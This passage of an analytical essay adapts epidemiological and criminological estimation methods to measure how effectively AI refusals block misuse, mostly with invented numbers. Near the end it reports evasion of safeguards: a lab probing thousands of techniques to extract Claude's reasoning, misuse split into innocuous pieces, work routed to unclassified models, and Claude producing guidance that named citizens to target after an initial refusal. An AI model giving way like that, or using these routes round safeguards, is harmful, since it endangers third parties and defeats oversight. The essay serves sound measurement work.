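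The concession about detection is also easy to miss because it takes up only half a sentence in the full study. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary for general readers, reports the rise from 33% to 56% but omits the concession. An analyst auditing a dataset should therefore read the longest version of its methods rather than rely on the announcement.

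The most useful missing numbers would also be the easiest for Anthropic to supply. They are the total number of accounts it banned for cyber misuse in each half-year and a rough risk level for the accounts excluded for lack of detail. These would show whether serious accounts had increased or simple ones had disappeared. If simple accounts had disappeared from the 832 but were still common among the excluded bans, the detail requirement would be the likely cause. If they had disappeared from all the bans, Anthropic would need its refusal logs to tell whether Claude had refused these users or fewer of them had tried. Without those numbers, the rise is not evidence for or against the refusals.

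## Estimating effectiveness from successful cases alone

Epidemiologists often have to estimate a vaccine's effectiveness from records that contain only sick people. Analysts can use the same methods on a misuse dataset, which contains only people who got help and did harm, if they have one number from outside the dataset.

Effectiveness is simple to calculate when researchers can follow everyone. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) gives the example of the main trial of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, which had 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. The two groups had almost the same total follow-up time, so the vaccine group had about 5% of the placebo group's risk, which means the vaccine's efficacy was 95%.

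### The screening method

The screening method estimates the same ratio without following people over time. Researchers first used it in 1980, and *Estimation of vaccine effectiveness using the screening method* (Farrington, 1993) made it popular. It uses two numbers, the vaccinated share of cases (p) and the vaccinated share of the population (v).

Suppose a population of N people has C cases. The vaccinated group contains vN people and pC cases, so its risk is pC/vN. By the same reasoning, the risk among unvaccinated people is (1 − p)C/(1 − v)N. Effectiveness is one minus the ratio of the two risks. C and N cancel, which leaves:

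effectiveness = 1 − [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − v)/v]

*An Assessment of the Screening Method to Evaluate Vaccine Effectiveness* (Cohen, Taylor and colleagues, 2012) applied this method to a pneumococcal vaccine for young children in the United States. In 2001, 38% of children in the population had received at least one dose, compared with 16% of children with the disease. The formula gives an effectiveness of about 70%.

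The method can work well when v is reliable. *Real-Time Monitoring of the Effectiveness of Six COVID-19 Vaccines* (Horváth, Ferenci and colleagues, 2022) used it in Hungary and got results similar to those of studies that had followed individuals in the same population.

### Sixty invented cases

For refusals, a strongly refusing model takes the place of the vaccine. Then p is the share of recorded successes that used such a model, and v is the share of would-be misusers who started with one. The formula estimates how much less often people succeed if they start with a strongly refusing model rather than a weakly refusing one. It leaves out people who never asked because they expected a refusal.

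Take an invented dataset of 60 recorded successes, 15 of them on strongly refusing models and 45 on weakly refusing ones, so that p = 0.25. If v is 0.8, then:

effectiveness = 1 − (0.25/0.75) × (0.2/0.8) = 92%

A more intuitive calculation gives the same number. The 20% of people who started with weakly refusing models produced 45 successes. The other 80% are four times as many people, so at the same rate they would have produced 180. They produced 15, which is 92% fewer.

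The answer changes a great deal with v:

| Share starting with a strongly refusing model (v) | Successes expected there if refusals had no effect | Successes recorded there | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11 | 15 | −33% |
| 0.25 | 15 | 15 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 68 | 15 | 78% |
| 0.8 | 180 | 15 | 92% |

The same 60 cases are compatible with refusals that stop almost everyone and with refusals that stop nobody.

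Random variation adds to the uncertainty, mostly when effectiveness is low. With 15 cases out of 60, a standard 95% interval runs from about 85% to 95% if v is 0.8, but from about 10% to 72% if v is 0.4. *Conditions of validation and use of the screening method* (1993) reports a similar pattern for the formula's bias, which can be very high for weak vaccines but is below 1% when efficacy exceeds 80%.

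The analyst also has to check that p is not too low. Someone who fails with a strongly refusing model and then succeeds with a weak one belongs in v, because they started with the strong model, but a case file may mention only the model that helped. If 15 of the 45 people in the weak group had started elsewhere, the correct p would be 0.5, and effectiveness at v = 0.8 would fall from 92% to 75%. Vaccine researchers have a similar problem with patients whose vaccinations are missing from the records. *Tick-borne encephalitis vaccine effectiveness and barriers to vaccination in Germany* checked its estimate by assuming that 32% of vaccinated cases had been misclassified as unvaccinated.

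### Why v is the weak point

Vaccine researchers can take v from a register or a large survey, but small errors in v can still ruin the estimate. Cohen and colleagues' yearly estimates for the pneumococcal vaccine ranged from 70% down to −240%. Taken literally, −240% would mean that the vaccine more than tripled the risk. A case-control study of the same vaccine found 75% effectiveness for 2001 to 2004. By 2009, 97% of children had received a dose, and at that level, raising v by one percentage point cuts (1 − v)/v by about a third.

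Besides high coverage, another problem was that the vaccine had nearly eliminated the bacterial types it covers, so most of the remaining cases came from other types. When Cohen and colleagues counted only the covered types, the yearly estimates ranged from 62% to 97%. An analyst of refusals should likewise count only cases involving help that strongly refusing models are meant to refuse.

Pooling several years of data also distorted the estimate. It came to 86% for all types, although no single year's estimate was above 70%, because coverage and case numbers changed so much over the period. Misuse datasets often cover several years too, during which people may have switched models and the models' refusals may have changed.

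No register shows which model would-be misusers try first. Analysts can use market share instead, but criminals don't choose models the way ordinary customers do. If strongly refusing models have 80% of the market but only 40% of would-be misusers start with them, an analyst who uses market share will estimate the refusals' effectiveness at 92% instead of 50%. Using market share could also underestimate effectiveness, since some of the most capable models have the strongest safeguards and a misuser may want the most capable model available.

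Even a perfect figure for v would not be enough if different sorts of people choose different models. In this invented example, refusals have no effect at all:

| | Start with weak refusals | Do harm | Start with strong refusals | Do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced criminals | 150 | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| Beginners | 350 | 7 | 450 | 9 |
| Everyone | 500 | 37 | 500 | 19 |

Experienced criminals do harm 20% of the time and beginners 2% of the time, whichever model they start with. But the screening method gives an effectiveness of 49% when applied to both groups together. This result is confounded because experienced criminals prefer the weakly refusing models. The analyst can remove the confounding here by calculating effectiveness separately for each group, which gives zero for both. Horváth and colleagues did something similar by age group, using a regression version of the formula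 that also produces confidence intervals. To do this for refusals, an analyst would need separate values of v for experienced criminals and beginners, which are even harder to find than a single v.

### Looking for a comparison group

The records themselves can sometimes supply v. Road-safety researchers want to know the age and sex of the drivers on the road, but traffic counts rarely record either. *Sex Differences in the Amount and Patterns of Car-Driving Exposure in Spain* uses collisions in which only one driver had made an error. It treats the other drivers as a random sample of the people driving at those places and times, on the grounds that they were involved by chance.

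Epidemiologists more often use a case-control study. They compare the vaccination rate among people who have a disease with the rate among people from the same population who don't. For refusals, the controls would be people who intended misuse and wanted the same kind of help but did no harm, and a misuse dataset doesn't include them.

The test-negative design makes controls easier to find. Patients come to a clinic with similar symptoms and all take the same test, for example for influenza. Those who test positive are the cases, and those who test negative are the controls. Suppose that 20 of 100 cases and 100 of 200 controls are vaccinated. The odds of vaccination are 20/80 among the cases and 100/100 among the controls, so effectiveness is 1 − 0.25/1, or 75%. Because everyone in the study sought care, the design removes much of the bias from differences between people who go to a doctor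 and people who stay at home.

The comparison group can also be people with another form of the same disease. Su, Chuang and colleagues (2021), in *Application of the screening and indirect cohort methods*, studied a pneumococcal vaccine in people aged 75 and over in Taiwan. Among patients infected with bacterial types that the vaccine covers, 249 were vaccinated and 598 were not. Among patients with other types, 86 were vaccinated and 118 were not. These counts give an effectiveness of 43%, or 39% after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, health and year. The screening method, with v taken from the national register, gave 43%. The close agreement suggests that patients with the uncovered types were a reasonable substitute for the population.

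The equivalent for refusals would be criminals who used AI only for help that no model refuses. If the police searched the phone of everyone they arrested for online fraud, the cases would be the people who got a model to build a fake bank website, and the comparison group would be the people who used a model only to translate ordinary messages. If 30 of 50 people in the comparison group had started with a strongly refusing model, the odds of having done so would be 30/20. The odds for the 60 invented cases are 15/45, so effectiveness would be 78%, the same as in the screening method with v = 0.6.

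This figure could be too high if refusals push people into the comparison group. *Test-Negative Designs with Multiple Testing Sources* explains that the design works only if the vaccine does not affect the illnesses in that group, and refusals could easily break the equivalent rule. A fraudster who is refused a fake website might buy one from a criminal supplier, use the model only for translation, and so be counted in the comparison group. If 10 of the 30 people had done this, the estimate without them would be 67%. The Russian-speaking criminals in OpenAI's malware case did something similar when they switched to asking for harmless components.

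Users' choice of model can also bias the estimate. Someone who wants a fake bank website may go straight to a model with weak refusals because they expect other models to refuse, while someone who wants a translation has no reason to do this. The formula would count this avoidance as effectiveness even if it prevented no fraud.

As far as the public record shows, no suitable comparison group exists. News databases usually leave out the model's name, court cases that cite chatbot logs are rare, and a provider's reports cover mainly its own products. Even with a better dataset, the test-negative design's success with vaccines would not guarantee that it works here. Researchers have validated the design extensively for influenza, but *The need for a clinical case definition in test-negative design studies* warns that its suitability needs checking again for each new use.

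### If some successes are easier to record

So far, the calculations have assumed that a success has the same chance of entering the dataset whichever model the person used. Let c be the chance for a success on a strongly refusing model divided by the chance for one on a weakly refusing model. The corrected formula is:

effectiveness = 1 − [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − v)/v] ÷ c

For the 60 invented cases, it gives:

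| Relative chance of being recorded (c) | v = 0.4 | v = 0.6 | v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −100% | 11% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 78% | 92% |
| 2 | 75% | 89% | 96% |

An analyst can also calculate how unequal the recording would have to be to account for the whole effect. At v = 0.8, a success on a strongly refusing model would have to be only a twelfth as likely to enter the dataset as one on a weakly refusing model. That seems unlikely, so the conclusion that refusals have some effect would be fairly robust. At v = 0.4, a success on the strongly refusing model would only have to be half as likely to enter the dataset.

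In practice c is probably above 1. The large companies that build strongly refusing models employ investigators and publish cases, while no provider monitors a criminal who runs an open model on a private computer. Journalists are also more likely to recognise a famous product. If c is above 1, the uncorrected formula makes refusals look less effective than they are. However, people who get past strong refusals may be unusually good at hiding, which would lower c.

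Vaccine researchers can reduce this problem by using objective outcomes, such as death or admission to intensive care. *COVID-19 vaccination status and testing rates in Finland* points out that differences in who seeks a test can bias estimates based on infections, but not those based on these outcomes. An analyst of refusals could similarly count only the harms that somebody would almost certainly notice, such as deaths or the shutdown of a hospital's computers. This would help less than it does with vaccines, because investigators could notice the harm and still miss the part that AI played. It would also leave very few cases.

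### Worst-case bounds

An analyst who can't defend a single value for the missing information can instead work out every answer that the data allow. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, known as partial identification. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) explains that an analyst who knows nothing about the missing cases can still calculate the lowest and highest possible values of a share. The gap between them equals the proportion of cases that are missing.

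Case files that do not name a model make the estimate less certain. Suppose the invented dataset had 40 more successes with no model named, making 100 in total. If none of the 40 involved a strongly refusing model, p would be 15%, and if all of them did, it would be 55%. The range for p is 40 percentage points wide because 40% of the cases do not name a model. With v = 0.8, effectiveness is then between 69% and 96%. An analyst who drops the 40 cases and reports 92% is assuming that they have the same mix of models as the other 60.

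The people missing from the dataset altogether create a much wider range of possible estimates. If the analyst in the earlier example (60 cases, v = 0.8) somehow knew that 1,000 people tried to get help and that every harm was recorded, the analyst could work out that 800 people started with a strongly refusing model and 15 of them did harm, while 45 of the other 200 did. But the analyst still wouldn't know how many of the 800 would have done harm without refusals.

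| Assumptions about the 800 people | Harms without refusals | Harms prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 800 | −15 to 785 |
| Refusals never cause harm | 15 to 800 | 0 to 785 |
| Also, without refusals they would do harm no more often than the other 200 people | 15 to 180 | 0 to 165 |
| Also, without refusals they would do harm exactly as often as the other 200 people | 180 | 165 |

With no assumptions, the range includes the possibility that refusals caused all 15 harms, perhaps by sending people to a more effective tool. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), worst-case bounds like these often include zero and so have little practical interest.

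The assumption that the 800 would do harm no more often than the 200 narrows the range most. With it, the analyst also doesn't need to know how many people tried, since the upper limit of 180 is the 45 harms multiplied by the ratio of 80 to 20. The last row gives the screening method's answer, because 165 is 92% of 180.

*Causal Inference under Outcome-Based Sampling with Monotonicity Assumptions* (Jun and Lee, 2020) applies similar reasoning to drug gangs in Rio de Janeiro. About 90% of the gang members in a survey were not in school, compared with 46% of men aged 10 to 25 in the city's slums. After adjustment for age, race and other characteristics, the odds ratio was 15. If similar young men had left school at random, leaving school would have made them 15 times as likely to join a gang. Jun and Lee did not find that assumption plausible. They assumed only that leaving school never makes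 someone less likely to join, and that those who left were at least as likely as those who stayed to have joined anyway. Under these assumptions, leaving school multiplies the risk by at most 15 and at least 1, which would mean no effect. Similarly, the screening method's 92% becomes an upper limit, and the lower limit is zero.

Even that upper limit of 165 prevented harms could be too low. It is reasonable if experienced criminals seek out weakly refusing models, because the 200 people would then be the more dangerous group. But if the most determined people want the most capable models, and those models refuse strongly, the 800 might do harm more often than the 200 without refusals, and they would also have help from better models.

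Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusions less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) therefore recommends reporting how much each assumption narrows the range, as the table does. A reader who rejects an assumption can then use the range in the row above it.

### When the range is too wide to use

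A wide range can still be useful. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) studies Illinois in April 2020, when only about 0.5% of people had test results. With no assumption about everyone else, the range of possible infection rates spanned more than 99 percentage points. The paper then assumes that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, which was credible because tests went mainly to people with symptoms or known contacts. Together with a rough range for how often negative results were wrong, this assumption put the infection rate between 0.1% and 51.7%. That range is still very wide, but the same method showed that at most 8.6% of infected people in Italy had died, compared with 12.5% of confirmed cases.

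An estimated range for the harms prevented by refusals can settle a decision only if every value in the range would lead to the same choice. Suppose a developer would keep a costly safeguard only if it prevented at least 50 harms a year. A range of 0 to 165 includes values on both sides of that threshold, so the analyst should report that the estimate doesn't settle the decision rather than offer the midpoint. The same range would be enough to reject a company's claim to have prevented 500 harms, if the assumptions behind the upper limit hold.

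The statistician William Cochran considered worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers but later played them down because he found them too wide to be useful. Manski replies that if credible assumptions leave a wide range, researchers should accept that they cannot draw a stronger conclusion. Analysts of refusals will often have to do the same. If an analyst of the 60 cases can establish only that v lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and c between 0.5 and 2, effectiveness could be anywhere from 0% to 96%, even if people's choice of model has nothing to do with how dangerous they are. Another 60 cases with the same split would reduce the random error but leave that range unchanged. Narrowing it would require better evidence about where would-be misusers start or how their successes are discovered.

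## Estimating the number of attempts that nobody recorded

Criminologists call the crimes missing from police records the dark figure of crime. They estimate it mainly with victim surveys, in which interviewers ask a large random sample of people what crimes they suffered over a fixed period, whether or not they reported them. The US National Crime Victimization Survey covers about 240,000 people in 150,000 households. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, formerly the British Crime Survey, began in 1982. Both surveys count attempted crimes as well as completed ones, so they include the failed attempts that misuse datasets lack.

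### What failed burglaries reveal

*Burglary of Domestic Dwellings* (Budd, 1999) reports that the British survey estimated 1,639,000 domestic burglaries in England and Wales in 1997. In 761,000 of them (46%), the burglar failed to get in. Victims reported 78% of the completed burglaries to the police but only 45% of the failed ones. The police would therefore have heard about roughly 685,000 completed burglaries and 342,000 failed ones, and an analyst using those reports would have put the failure rate at 33%.

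Budd used the share of failed attempts to study whether burglar alarms, security lights, deadlocks, window locks, and window bars or grilles protect homes.

| Devices in the home at the time | Burglaries in which the burglar failed to get in |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| One | 46% |
| Two | 57% |
| Three or more | 56% |

These percentages are the burglary equivalent of an attempt block rate. A burglar's chance of getting in was 43% with two devices, about a third lower than the 65% with none. The data are observational, so differences between the homes or the burglars could explain some of the gap.

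The survey also recorded what security each victim had at the time of the burglary. Of households that suffered a completed burglary, 19% had an alarm at the time, but 34% had one by the time of the interview, compared with 24% of households with no burglary. An analyst who had only the later figures might conclude that alarms attract burglars. Studies of refusals have the same problem if a company tightens its safeguards after misuse, so the analyst needs to know which safeguards were running on the day of each attempt.

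The failure rate leaves out burglars who noticed an alarm and walked on. Thompson, Tseloni and Tilley (2018) argue in *Which security devices reduce burglary?* that some devices mainly deter burglars from choosing a home, while others physically stop them. They say studies should analyse completed and attempted burglaries separately to avoid missing this difference.

The failure rate can be misleading on its own, as the trend over time shows. Farrell (2016), in *Attempted Crime and the Crime Drop*, found that completed burglaries, including those of sheds and garages, fell by 21% between 1993 and 1997, while attempts fell by only 2.1%. Farrell attributes this to better security stopping burglars who hadn't yet learned to give up. After several failures, many of them gave up, and attempts fell too.

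By then the failure rate had dropped back. Burglars got in on 57% of occasions in 1993, 53% in 1997 and about 60% from 2004 onwards, according to figures from Budd and from *Domestic burglary drop and the security hypothesis* (Tseloni, Farrell and colleagues, 2017). But the number of burglaries fell by 64% between 1993 and 2011/12, and Tseloni and colleagues conclude that security caused the decline in the 1990s. Someone who compared only the success rates at the start and end of the period would think that security had achieved nothing. Refusals could produce the same rise and fall in the block rate.

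Victim surveys can't supply the equivalent numbers for AI misuse because a refused request usually has no victim who could report it. A homeowner may find a door frame splintered by a failed burglar, but a fraudster's intended victims see no sign of a refused request. The 1998 British survey left out fraud partly because even victims of a completed fraud may not know about it.

Surveys can still help measure a later stage of some crimes. Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining census data with survey data on exposure to scams to estimate how many people have encountered fraud that uses AI voice clones. The estimate would include failed scams, such as calls where the target hung up. But these scammers already had a voice clone, so the survey would not show how many others a voice-cloning tool had turned away.

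### Comparing two lists

Capture-recapture is a way of estimating how many people are missing from every list. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If 40% of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about 40% of all the fish in the lake.

Here is an invented version for misuse. A provider flags 400 accounts for attempted fraud, each belonging to a different person. An outside source, such as a police force, names 150 people who used the same model for fraud, and 60 of them are among the provider's 400. The provider therefore caught 60 of the 150 people whom the police found independently, or 40%. If it also caught 40% of everyone else, its 400 accounts are 40% of the total:

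total = 400 × 150 ÷ 60 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 490 different people, so about 510 are on neither.

The simple formula tends to slightly overestimate the total when the overlap is small. The statistician Douglas Chapman's standard correction adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which gives (401 × 151 ÷ 61) − 1, or 992. The 95% interval is about 820 to 1,170.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) sets out four assumptions behind the basic formula: nobody joins or leaves the population between the two lists, everyone has the same chance of being caught, being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other, and the analyst matches people correctly between the lists. The last assumption is hard to satisfy when misusers use false names and several accounts.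 If the analyst recognises only 40 of the 60 people who are on both lists, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,500.

The assumption about equal chances causes the opposite error if the same people are easy for both sources to catch. Suppose there are really 2,000 fraudsters, of whom 400 are careless and 1,600 are careful:

| | People | Flagged by provider | Named by police | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
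| Careless | 400 | 240 | 90 | 54 |
| Careful | 1,600 | 160 | 60 | 6 |
| Everyone | 2,000 | 400 | 150 | 60 |

The bottom row has the same 400, 150 and 60 as before, so the formula still gives 1,000, which is half the true number. Careless people are six times as likely as careful ones to be on either list. They make up most of the police list, so the provider appears to catch 40% of fraudsters when it really catches 20%.

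An analyst who can tell the two groups apart can fix this by applying the formula to each. That gives 240 × 90 ÷ 54 = 400 careless people and 160 × 60 ÷ 6 = 1,600 careful ones. But the second estimate depends on only six matches, and in real data the analyst may have no way to identify the careful people.

The lists can also affect each other directly. If the provider passes names to the police, the overlap grows and the estimate is again too low. If the provider's bans make people stop before the police notice them, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

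A third list lets the analyst allow for links between pairs of lists. The analyst must still assume that there is no additional link involving all three, which can't be tested with the data. Dulce Rubio and colleagues used three lists to estimate that there were 59,441 deaths in Gaza between October 2023 and June 2024, with a 95% interval from 50,708 to 68,173. This is about 26% above the official count but about 10% below previous estimates, so the choice of method made a noticeable difference even with lists of identified people.

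Researchers can sometimes build several lists out of one database. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) separated a database of migrant deaths by source and estimated that it contained between 62% and 81% of the deaths. An analyst could try the same with an AI incident database by treating each news outlet as a list, although outlets copy one another's stories. This would estimate unreported harms rather than failed attempts.

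The fraud example has a similar limit. Capture-recapture can only estimate the number of people whom both sources could have recorded, and the police rarely hear of someone who gave up after a refusal. The estimated 1,000 would therefore mostly be fraudsters who carried on, with this model or by other means.

If two providers could match accounts without exposing their users, the second provider's flags would make a better comparison list, because people who were refused could appear on both lists. But those lists would not be independent either. People often try a second model because the first refused them, which increases the overlap, while people who got what they wanted from the first have no reason to try another.

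### Using repeat entries on one list

When there is only one list, the number of people who appear on it more than once can indicate how many never appear. Suppose a provider has flagged 300 accounts once and 60 accounts twice over a year. If each account's flags occur at random and at the same average rate, λ, the number flagged twice should be λ/2 times the number flagged once. Here 60/300 is 0.2, so λ is 0.4. By the same logic, the number flagged once should be λ times the number never flagged, so there should be 300/0.4, or 750, accounts that the provider never flagged. The general formula is:

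never flagged ≥ (flagged once)² ÷ (2 × flagged twice)

Anne Chao showed that this estimate is a lower bound when accounts have different rates. Accounts with very low rates are rarely flagged even once, so they add little to either count but a lot to the number of unflagged accounts. In this example, the estimated lower bound is 750 unflagged accounts, with a standard error of about 130.

A truncated Poisson model applies the same idea to more of the data. The Poisson distribution gives the probability that a random event happens to someone zero times, once, twice and so on. "Truncated" means the analyst fits it without the zeros, because people with no events aren't in the records. The model can also let the rate vary with age, criminal history and other known characteristics.

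van der Heijden, Cruyff and van Houwelingen (2003), in *Estimating the Size of a Criminal Population from Police Records*, applied the model to arrests in five Dutch police regions. If someone with a given background has a 25% chance of being arrested at least once, then each such person in the records represents three similar people whom the police never arrested. Adding these up over everyone in the records gives the total.

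In 1998 and 1999, the police in these regions arrested 2,561 people once for illegally possessing a gun, 72 twice and 5 three times. The model estimated a total of 62,722 offenders from these 2,638 people, with a 95% interval from 43,973 to 81,471. By that estimate, the police had caught about 4% of offenders. The interval is so wide because the estimate depends heavily on the 77 people arrested more than once.

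For drunk driving in 2000, the records contained 9,419 people and the model estimated 113,771. Van der Heijden and colleagues treat this estimate as a lower bound, because tests showed that drivers still differed in ways that their recorded characteristics didn't explain. Leaving those characteristics out of the model would have lowered the estimate to 78,710. *Sensitivity analysis and calibration of population size estimates* (Cruyff and Van der Heijden, 2014) describes this kind of underestimate as a frequent problem with the model.

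Even a perfect estimate covers only people who could have been arrested. Van der Heijden and colleagues give the example of someone whose gun is safely buried at home. The AI equivalents are a person who words every request so innocently that the safety classifier never flags it, and a person who uses an open model on a private computer. The first may be getting the help that the provider wants to prevent.

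### When a flag changes what happens next

Both methods assume that one entry on the list doesn't change a person's chance of another. Van der Heijden and colleagues worried that this assumption might not hold for arrests. Detention or a decision to stop carrying a gun prevents a second arrest, which makes repeat entries too rare and the estimate too high. If the police watch people more closely after an arrest, repeat entries become too common and the estimate is too low. The researchers studied arrest reports and interviewed officers, and concluded that changes in police behaviour had little effect. For example, the police caught most drunk drivers by stopping every passing car. The researchers had no such evidence about changes in offenders' behaviour.

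The error can be large. Chlebicki and Beręsewicz (2024), in *singleRcapture*, reanalysed Dutch police records of 1,880 immigrants without residence permits, 1,645 of whom appeared only once. A truncated Poisson model put the total at about 12,690. But a first police contact could lead to detention or deportation, leaving extra people with a single entry. A model that allowed for this gave about 6,700 and fitted the data much better. The two models also differed in other ways, so detention and deportation may not explain the whole gap. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric empirical likelihood inference for abundance from one-inflated capture–recapture data*, also warn that ignoring an excess of single entries can make estimates too high.

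AI providers cause this problem whenever they ban an account after a flag, since a banned account can't earn a second one. If the person opens a new account, the provider may even count one repeat offender as two people with one flag each. Refusals can have the opposite effect, because someone whose request the model refuses may immediately reword it and trigger another flag. The invented example shows how far each could move the answer:

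| | Flagged once | Flagged twice | Chao's formula for never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags don't affect later flags | 300 | 60 | 750 |
| Bans prevent 30 of the second flags | 330 | 30 | 1,815 |
| Refusals prompt 60 extra second flags | 240 | 120 | 240 |

The number of people the provider never flagged is the same in all three rows. With bans, the formula no longer gives a lower bound, and with retries it still gives one, but it is too low to be much use. A real provider both bans and refuses people, so an analyst might not know whether the estimate is too high or too low.

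Some of these problems can be fixed. Van der Heijden and colleagues had to remove duplicate records of the same arrest, and a provider can similarly merge all the flags from one attempt, so that ten rewordings of a request count once. To account for bans, the analyst could use data from a period when the provider only warned people, or fit a model that allows for extra single entries. The provider could also check a random sample of accounts at regular intervals, much as the Dutch police stopped every car, and use only the flags from those checks. Bans would still remove people between checks, but closer scrutiny of known offenders would no longer inflate the number of repeat entries.

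### Planting test attempts

A provider has an option that criminologists mostly don't, which is to create attempts of its own. Suppose its staff make 200 realistic attempts to get harmful help, and the system blocks 160 of them, or 80%. If it also blocks 80% of real attempts, and its logs contain 4,000 blocked attempts, then:

real attempts = 4,000 ÷ 0.8 = 5,000

About 1,000 attempts therefore got through. This is capture-recapture in which the provider wrote the first list itself, so the provider knows exactly how many attempts on that list the system missed. The 4,000 refusals must include only harmful attempts, so the provider has to remove false refusals first.

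With 200 tests, random error is moderate. The 95% interval for the block rate is about 74% to 85%, which gives between 4,700 and 5,400 attempts. The number that got through is proportionally much less certain, at between 700 and 1,400.

A bigger risk is that the tests don't resemble real attempts. If the true block rate for real attempts is 95%, there were about 4,200 attempts and about 200 got through. If it's 50%, there were 8,000 and 4,000 got through. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal either error.

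Dividing the tests by type can make the estimate more accurate. Suppose 100 of the 200 tests were crude and 100 were skilled, and the system blocked 95 of the crude ones and 65 of the skilled ones. Staff then read the 4,000 real blocked attempts and find that 3,800 were crude and 200 were skilled. The estimate becomes 3,800 ÷ 0.95 plus 200 ÷ 0.65, or about 4,300 attempts instead of 5,000. The overall block rate of 80% was misleading because skilled attempts made up a much larger share of the tests than of real attempts.

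Airport security has used planted tests for years. In the United States, undercover staff try to get guns and simulated bombs past Transportation Security Administration screeners. In a 2015 investigation, the screeners missed 95% of the test items, according to The Blaze (2017), citing NBC News. If they also missed 95% of the guns that passengers tried to bring through, then for every 1,000 guns they found, another 19,000 would have got past them.

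That calculation would almost certainly give far too high a number. John Pistole, then head of the TSA, told Congress in 2013 that the testers were like "super terrorists", Good Morning America reports. They knew the exact screening procedures and could hide things in ways that even the best terrorists could not. A passenger who has forgotten about a gun in a backpack is much easier to catch. Tests like these are good for finding weaknesses, but their detection rate doesn't apply to ordinary passengers. Similarly, the detection rate for a company's expert testers doesn't apply to ordinary users, because the testers may know how its classifiers work and have weeks to defeat them.

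The airport tests also show that collecting results doesn't ensure that anyone can use them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies, observed 26 covert tests. GAO's *Aviation Security* found that the TSA had become better at running them, but a new process for fixing the weaknesses they exposed hadn't fully worked. The public version leaves out the test results for security reasons. AI companies have a similar reason to keep detailed results private, since a list of the tests that got through would show people how to misuse their models. They could more safely publish the number of tests, the overall block rate and how they chose the tests.

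The estimate depends most on how realistic the tests are. The easiest source of realistic tests is the provider's own collection of blocked attempts, but the system has already blocked those. Tests copied from them will produce a high block rate and too low an estimate of the attempts that got through. A better set would also include methods from known cases of successful misuse and from criminals' own discussions of how to avoid refusals. The tests would have to run on the live product through ordinary-looking accounts, because the provider's systems may treat known test accounts differently. Even then, the estimate would leave out people who never sent a request.

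## Counting refused requests in a provider's own logs

A provider's logs contain the failed attempts that public datasets leave out. They record refused requests, and usually what the same accounts did before and afterwards. But an analyst can't calculate the attempt block rate directly from them, because that rate concerns people and their goals, while logs record requests and accounts. Many of the refused requests, perhaps nearly all, also come from people who meant no harm.

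### What the logs contain

| Record | What an analyst can learn from it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks and fallbacks by a safety classifier | How many requests the classifier stopped, and when | Users and models without the classifier |
| Classifier scores | How close an unblocked request came to a block | Harmful requests that look innocent |
| Refusals by the model itself | What the model turned down | Refusals that look like cautious answers |
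| Later requests from the same account | Whether the person reworded the request, changed the subject or stopped | Anything the person did on another service |
| Payment details, devices and network addresses | Which accounts probably belong together | Stolen and shared accounts |
| Warnings, bans and appeals | How the provider reacted, and who objected | Misuse that the provider never noticed |

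A classifier block is easy to count because the system can log it automatically. The model's own refusal is just text, so a person or another classifier has to identify it.

The count of blocks leaves out users whose requests aren't checked by classifiers. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report says that customers with a legitimate business need can use its models without the real-time classifiers for biological and chemical weapons. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 of these exemptions. Other people use models that don't have the classifiers. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. All of the messages went to two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones block such work. Worrying research could therefore go on for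 weeks with hardly any blocks in the logs.

### Turning requests into attempts

The September report also shows how counting requests can go wrong. An AI lab wanted to extract the reasoning Claude writes before it answers and train its own model on it. The lab sent more than twelve thousand test requests, each trying a different technique. Anthropic's systems rejected the vast majority, but some got through, and the lab used what it learned from those to launch a larger campaign.

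Anthropic doesn't give the exact number of rejections. If it was 11,900 out of 12,000, the request block rate was over 99%, but the requests made up a single attempt, which succeeded. Including them would also distort the provider's totals. Suppose the provider received 1,000 other harmful requests on the same day and refused 900 of them. Adding the lab's requests would raise that day's request block rate from 90% to 98%, even though someone got past the safeguards.

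To count attempts instead, an analyst has to put the requests back together:

1. Start with each refused request and collect the account's other requests from before and after it, including those the model answered.
2. Join the requests that pursue the same goal, even if the wording differs.
3. Link accounts that seem to belong to one person or group, and separate the users of a shared account.
4. Set a rule for when an attempt ends, such as 30 days without a related request.
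5. Record whether the person ever got the help, in one answer or in pieces.

This procedure finds only attempts that were refused at least once. It misses anyone whose first request was answered, and the analyst has to look for them in traffic that no classifier flagged.

Grouping requests by goal matters because small changes in wording can decide whether a model refuses. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two requests for identical actions with different opening text. Three leading models refused one and carried out the other. If the same person sends both, the log contains a refusal and an answer for one successful attempt. Linder and colleagues also warn that attackers can split an operation into many requests that each contribute little. Software that groups requests by similar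 text would probably not group these together.

In a real case from the September report that has the same pattern, a user whom Anthropic linked to China's security services asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the state's term for suppressing dissent. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to target. An analyst who counted only refusals would have recorded this case as blocked.

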